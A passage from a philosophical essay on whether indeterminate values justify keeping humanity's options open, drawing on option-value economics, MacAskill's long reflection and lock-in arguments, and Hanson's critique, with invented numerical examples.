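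A less demanding region, however, would give present people less of a veto over what comes after them. They might accept a strange future partly because its inhabitants had thought about it and chosen it. If futures up to 1.5 away from each idealization were acceptable, instead of 1, the region would grow from 1.4 to 2.4, and a steady push would take 120 generations to remove the overlap instead of 70. The extra tolerance would also make present people's remaining objections harder to dismiss as attachment to their own customs, because those objections would apply only to futures that are unacceptable even on tolerant readings of their values.

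## The reply that indeterminacy favours keeping options open, 1974 to 2026

Even on tolerant readings of people's values, no fact ranks many pairs of futures, so the region of agreement cannot help anyone choose between them. Some writers conclude that nobody should choose yet. They can accept the argument as far as step 4 and still resist any drift that would remove the choice, because later people may be better placed to make it. Long before anyone applied this idea to the far future, economists explained why waiting can be valuable, but their explanation depends on a condition that may not hold when values are indeterminate.

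### Waiting to find out what a forest is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs is, in some important cases, itself a reason to restrict the project. A wilderness cannot be recovered once people build on it, so leaving it alone this year keeps both options open for next year.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual from the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), illustrates the reasoning with a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. People leave the forest standing for one period and then learn what the information is worth. Converting the forest to farmland at that point brings a total benefit of 140 in either case, while keeping it brings 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it is nearly worthless.

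Suppose the two cases are equally likely. A promise to keep the forest forever is then worth 190 on average, while waiting and doing whatever turns out best is worth 230. Farming the land immediately is the right choice only if it is worth more than 230. An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would have set that threshold at 190.

The difference of 40 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If *b*(*a*, *θ*) is the benefit of action *a* when the unknown facts are *θ*, then

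option value = E[max *b*(*a*, *θ*)] − max E[*b*(*a*, *θ*)].

The first term is the average result of learning *θ* and then taking the best action. The second is the best average result of choosing without learning *θ*. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. But waiting may have drawbacks, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning while the forest stands from the net value of leaving it standing.

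Keeping options open matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD manual reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, option value affected the decision much less than ordinary problems of valuation did. In a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the value people put on learning more before committing was over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

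Fisher adds that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. According to the OECD manual, too, people gain nothing by delay if they cannot resolve their ignorance.

### Flexibility for tastes that do not exist yet

Unlike a forest's genes, preferences may not already exist to be discovered. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. A woman might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or one that serves only steak. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In his formula, the value of a menu *M* is the sum, over every taste *s* she might have later, of max *U*ₛ(*x*), the value of the best item on *M* according to that taste.

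This seems to give flexibility a value even when there is no present fact about what the person wants. But the formula assumes that the woman's appetite this evening should determine what she eats. That assumption is reasonable for dinner. Applied across generations, it is close to what the argument about drift is meant to establish. If a Muncie mother of 1924 feared that the women of 1978 would want the wrong things, giving them more options would be dangerous by her standards. She could apply Kreps's formula only after deciding that their tastes count.

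### The long reflection

In a 2013 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential), Bostrom applied option value to humanity as a whole. He argued that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims have strong reason to preserve and improve their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it.

MacAskill turned this into a larger proposal in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He imagined a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He thought this could be worth many centuries before humanity does anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. He compares present society to molten glass that has not yet set. Stein summarizes the point in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* by saying that we should avoid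 imposing our judgments on later generations, who may disagree with us and will probably have greater insight.

The reference to insight implies that there is something to discover. Bostrom also wrote of uncertainty about our aims, which suggests that there is an answer to find. MacAskill's later essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), is less clear about whether there is one. "Viatopia" is his name for a state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that may be, and the long reflection is one version of it. He compares humanity to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground to look around, and also to a teenager who has no career plan but knows that a good education will keep her options open. The adventurers' destination exists whether or not they can see it, but there may be no career that is already ideal for the teenager, and her education will partly determine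 what she comes to want.

If humanity is like the adventurers, the economists' reasoning applies. If it is more like the teenager, waiting needs some other justification, and *Viatopia* offers part of one. MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe, whatever its people's aims. Such goods could be worth having on every admissible idealization, even if nobody ever found out which was right. But they would be just as useful to successors whose aims we would all reject. Workers who had come to love the drab labour in Bostrom's second future could use abundance and scientific knowledge to do more of it.

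### When there is nothing to learn

The case for keeping options open depends heavily on learning, as an example with invented numbers shows. A and B are the only admissible idealizations of present people's values. Future X is worth 10 on A and 0 on B, future Y is the reverse, and waiting subtracts 1 from the outcome's value on both.

| Choice | Worth on A | Worth on B |
|---|---|---|
| Take X now | 10 | 0 |
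| Take Y now | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then take X | 9 | −1 |
| Wait, then take Y | −1 | 9 |
| Wait, then take a compromise worth 8 on each | 7 | 7 |

Suppose first that one of the two idealizations is right, that the odds are even, and that reflection will reveal which. Choosing now is worth 5 on average, while waiting is worth 9, because people will then pick the right future and lose only 1 to the delay. By Fisher's formula, the option value is 5, or 4 after subtracting that loss.

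Now suppose that neither idealization is right, so reflection will reveal nothing. Waiting and then taking X is worse than taking X now on both A and B, and the same is true of Y. Indeterminacy therefore removes the usual case for waiting, and it also makes waiting a determinate mistake if people will end up with a future they could have had at the start.

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, make a similar point about individuals. A person who cannot compare two options but expects to be able to later has a reason to postpone choosing. If the options are incomparable in themselves, a person who recognises this will see no use in postponing, and may even prefer a smaller menu. In their example, the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner at Auschwitz must decide which of her two children will die. More time would not have helped her, and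 she would surely rather not have had the choice. They connect this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which someone may yet resolve, and assertive incompleteness, which is final.

Other economists define indecision in terms of waiting. The dissertation *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* defines a person as indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers to postpone choosing. This makes indecision observable in experiments. But someone who has concluded that nothing will ever settle the matter, and so sees no point in delay, would not count as indecisive. The definition therefore fits uncertainty about one's values much better than it fits indeterminacy.

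In practice, people do not know which of the two situations they are in. Let *r* be the probability that reflection would reveal a right answer. If we put everything on one scale, waiting gains 4 if reflection would reveal one and loses 1 if it would not, so waiting is worthwhile when 4*r* > 1 − *r*, or *r* > 0.2. With these numbers, someone who is three-quarters sure that values are indeterminate should still wait. Gloor's wager on convergence assumed that deferring to reflection loses nothing if there is no answer. Here it does lose something, but the case for waiting holds as long as that loss is small.

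### Learning about the options instead

There may be something to learn even if no fact makes A or B right. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first each thinks they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have nearly everything they wanted.

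London and Mohseni generalize this. A person who picks a vaguely described option accepts a mixture of the different versions it could turn out to be. If she first refines the option by working out what those versions are, she can pick the best one. They prove that refining has positive expected value when she thinks the versions might differ in value and doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower her estimate of the option on average. They also consider someone with two values that favour different options, such as honesty and compassion. Unless she is certain that no option is best by both values, refining might reveal one, and then she wouldn't have to decide how much weight each value deserves.

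This is the best answer I know of to the objection that there is nothing to learn, because it doesn't assume there is a fact about which idealization is right.

 

In the table, such an option is a compromise worth 8 on each idealization, or 7 after subtracting the loss from waiting. This is determinately better than tossing a coin between X and Y, which is worth 5 on each, but not determinately better than taking X now, which is worth 10 on A. So if two groups favour different futures and are equally likely to win a struggle over them, both have reason to wait. Suppose a compromise turns up only with probability *q*, and otherwise they toss the coin after waiting. Waiting is then worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*) on each idealization, which exceeds 5 when *q* is above a third. London and Mohseni prove only that the chance is greater than zero, so their theorem does not settle whether a long reflection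 would be worth the delay.

London and Mohseni also give a rule for when to stop. If each round of refinement takes the same effort and the expected gains shrink towards zero, a person should continue until the expected gain from the next round is too small to justify the effort. This rule gives reflection the non-arbitrary stopping point that Carlsmith could not find, but only for someone who can already estimate the gains. It also assumes that she is specifying commitments she already has. They set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, so their result does not cover people whose values drift while they reflect.

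Waiting could also be worthwhile if people partly create their values by choosing, as Carlsmith suggests. A later generation might try both ways of living, commit to one, and get a future worth 9 by the values it had settled on. But present people could commit today and get 10, so waiting is better only if it somehow improves the commitment. Committing to a value must also differ from merely ending up with it, or any drift would count as making values determinate.

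### When the later chooser has drifted

So far, the people who choose later have had the same two idealizations as the people who waited. Suppose instead that, with probability *p*, they have drifted and will pick something worth 0 on both A and B. If reflection would otherwise have revealed the right answer, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1, which exceeds the 5 from choosing now by coin toss only if *p* is below 0.4. If waiting can produce at best the compromise, it is worth 8(1 − *p*) − 1, which exceeds 5 only if *p* is below 0.25.

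These limits are hard to meet in a reflection that lasts centuries. If the chance of such drift is 5% per generation, *p* passes 0.4 after ten generations, or about 250 years. At 1% per generation, people could reflect for fifty generations, or 1,250 years. Anyone who favours a long reflection therefore has a strong reason to slow this kind of drift.

Small, predictable drift can undermine waiting too. Suppose the present generation can make an irreversible decision or leave it to one of the next three. Knowledge improves with each generation, but values move further away, and the cost of the difference grows with its square. With invented numbers, the costs to the present generation are:

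| Who decides | Cost of ignorance | Cost of drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Children | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Grandchildren | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The present generation would like its children to decide. But the grandchildren would rather pass the decision on, since they would lose 5 by deciding in ignorance and only 2 by allowing one more generation of drift. The children, knowing this, would also pass it on, because they would lose 10 by deciding and only 8 by leaving it to the great-grandchildren. The present generation can therefore expect the great-grandchildren to decide, at a loss of 18, so it decides now, at a loss of 15. It would lose less if it could make its children decide, but that would bind them in at least one respect.

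An option is also worth little if the people who hold it have no wish to use it. Workers who loved their drab labour might have the wealth and freedom to choose another life and never consider doing so. Keeping options open therefore requires much less than preserving everything people now value, but it does require preserving some attitudes as well as resources, above all a willingness to reconsider.

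### Which kinds of drift this gives a reason to resist

The forest in the economists' example can be put to either use until someone clears it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that humanity's options may close sooner and less visibly. Rulers could instruct an artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do most intellectual work, to enforce a constitution indefinitely, and could store copies of the original system to check that its successors remained faithful. Leaders might stop dying of old age. The first groups to settle other star systems might be able to defend them forever.

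A ruler would not need all of this at once, because a government that could make itself secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI systems taking power from people.

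One of MacAskill's mechanisms concerns preserving present values. People may become able to choose exactly what their children and their AI systems will want. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in a similar way, so designing the next generation to agree with us could end that progress. On this view, copying the values of 1924 into every later child in Muncie would be as bad as copying those of 1978.

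The argument for keeping options open thus supports resisting drift that would be hard to undo, and resisting lock-in no matter whose values are locked in. It gives no reason to reverse ordinary changes of opinion. Muncie's change looks easy to reverse, since Americans' preference for children who think for themselves later weakened without anyone having to restore an older way of life. Bostrom's world without consciousness is at the other extreme, because nobody would be left who could want to reverse it. Most cases lie between these two. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and how far they could undo it if they tried.

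Some options are also worth closing. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert, in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017), examine someone who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under assumptions common in research on menus, they find that even slight indecisiveness requires this person to favour flexibility in every choice. She cannot consistently follow the rule and also want to remove a temptation, as a smoker does by keeping no cigarettes in the house. A civilization has such temptations too. If a future is unacceptable on every admissible idealization, ruling it out loses nothing of value on any of them and protects against later choosers whose values have drifted. A defender of open options should therefore apply the rule only where the idealizations disagree.

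### Who would hold the options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests keeping options open by preventing autocracy, delaying the settlement of space, and slowing any period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps twenty years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed nineteen years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and five years later started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

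An expiry date stops a law from outlasting its supporters. It gives less protection against drift in the values of the people who vote on renewal, and none if someone has designed those people to approve.

Several of these measures also need a strong authority to enforce them, and Hanson objects to them for that reason. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 response to the book, he says values could stop changing either because a single power with stable values takes over the world or because competition gradually selects the fittest values. He thinks MacAskill worries so much about the second that he overlooks how his remedies could cause the first. Any power able to impose a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could also lock in everyone's values. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such regulators than under competition alone. He also doubts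 that deliberation has changed values much so far. If he is right, the long reflection would be less useful as well as dangerous.

Hanson worries less about takeover if nobody builds a central power. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values still change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* partly answers this, because no nation has ever been able to consult an exact copy of its founders. But that answer strengthens his main objection, because a regulator could use the same copying technology.

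The earlier example roughly illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that reflection would reveal the right answer, but that without central control the chance of drift is 0.5. Waiting is then worth 4, less than the 5 from choosing now. A central authority reduces the chance of drift to 0.1, but with probability *c* it imposes values worth 0 on both idealizations. Waiting under the authority is worth 10 × 0.9 × (1 − *c*) − 1, or 8 − 9*c*, so it beats choosing now only if *c* is below a third, and nobody has a good estimate of *c*.

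MacAskill recognizes part of the problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox": people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His examples include free speech and perhaps international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He argues that without such protections, military and cultural competition would decide how the future goes.

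Anything people lock in to keep options open will favour some values over others. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from MacAskill's book recommending that, if lock-in is unavoidable, we should push towards open-minded and morally exploratory values. The post complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. A Muncie mother whose conscience bound her to her church might not want her descendants to go on exploring alternatives to it, and one of her admissible idealizations might agree with her. Locking in openness would still exclude less than locking in the church, because her descendants would be free to join the church if they chose, while locking in the church would prevent them from leaving.

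MacAskill also explains why people in power may refuse to leave anything open. Failing to lock in good values can look reckless if fascists might one day take over, and a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. If both sides reason this way and are equally strong, they face the coin toss between X and Y, and each would do better to wait for a compromise. But waiting is safe only if each side can trust the other not to seize control in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to prevent that could seize control itself.
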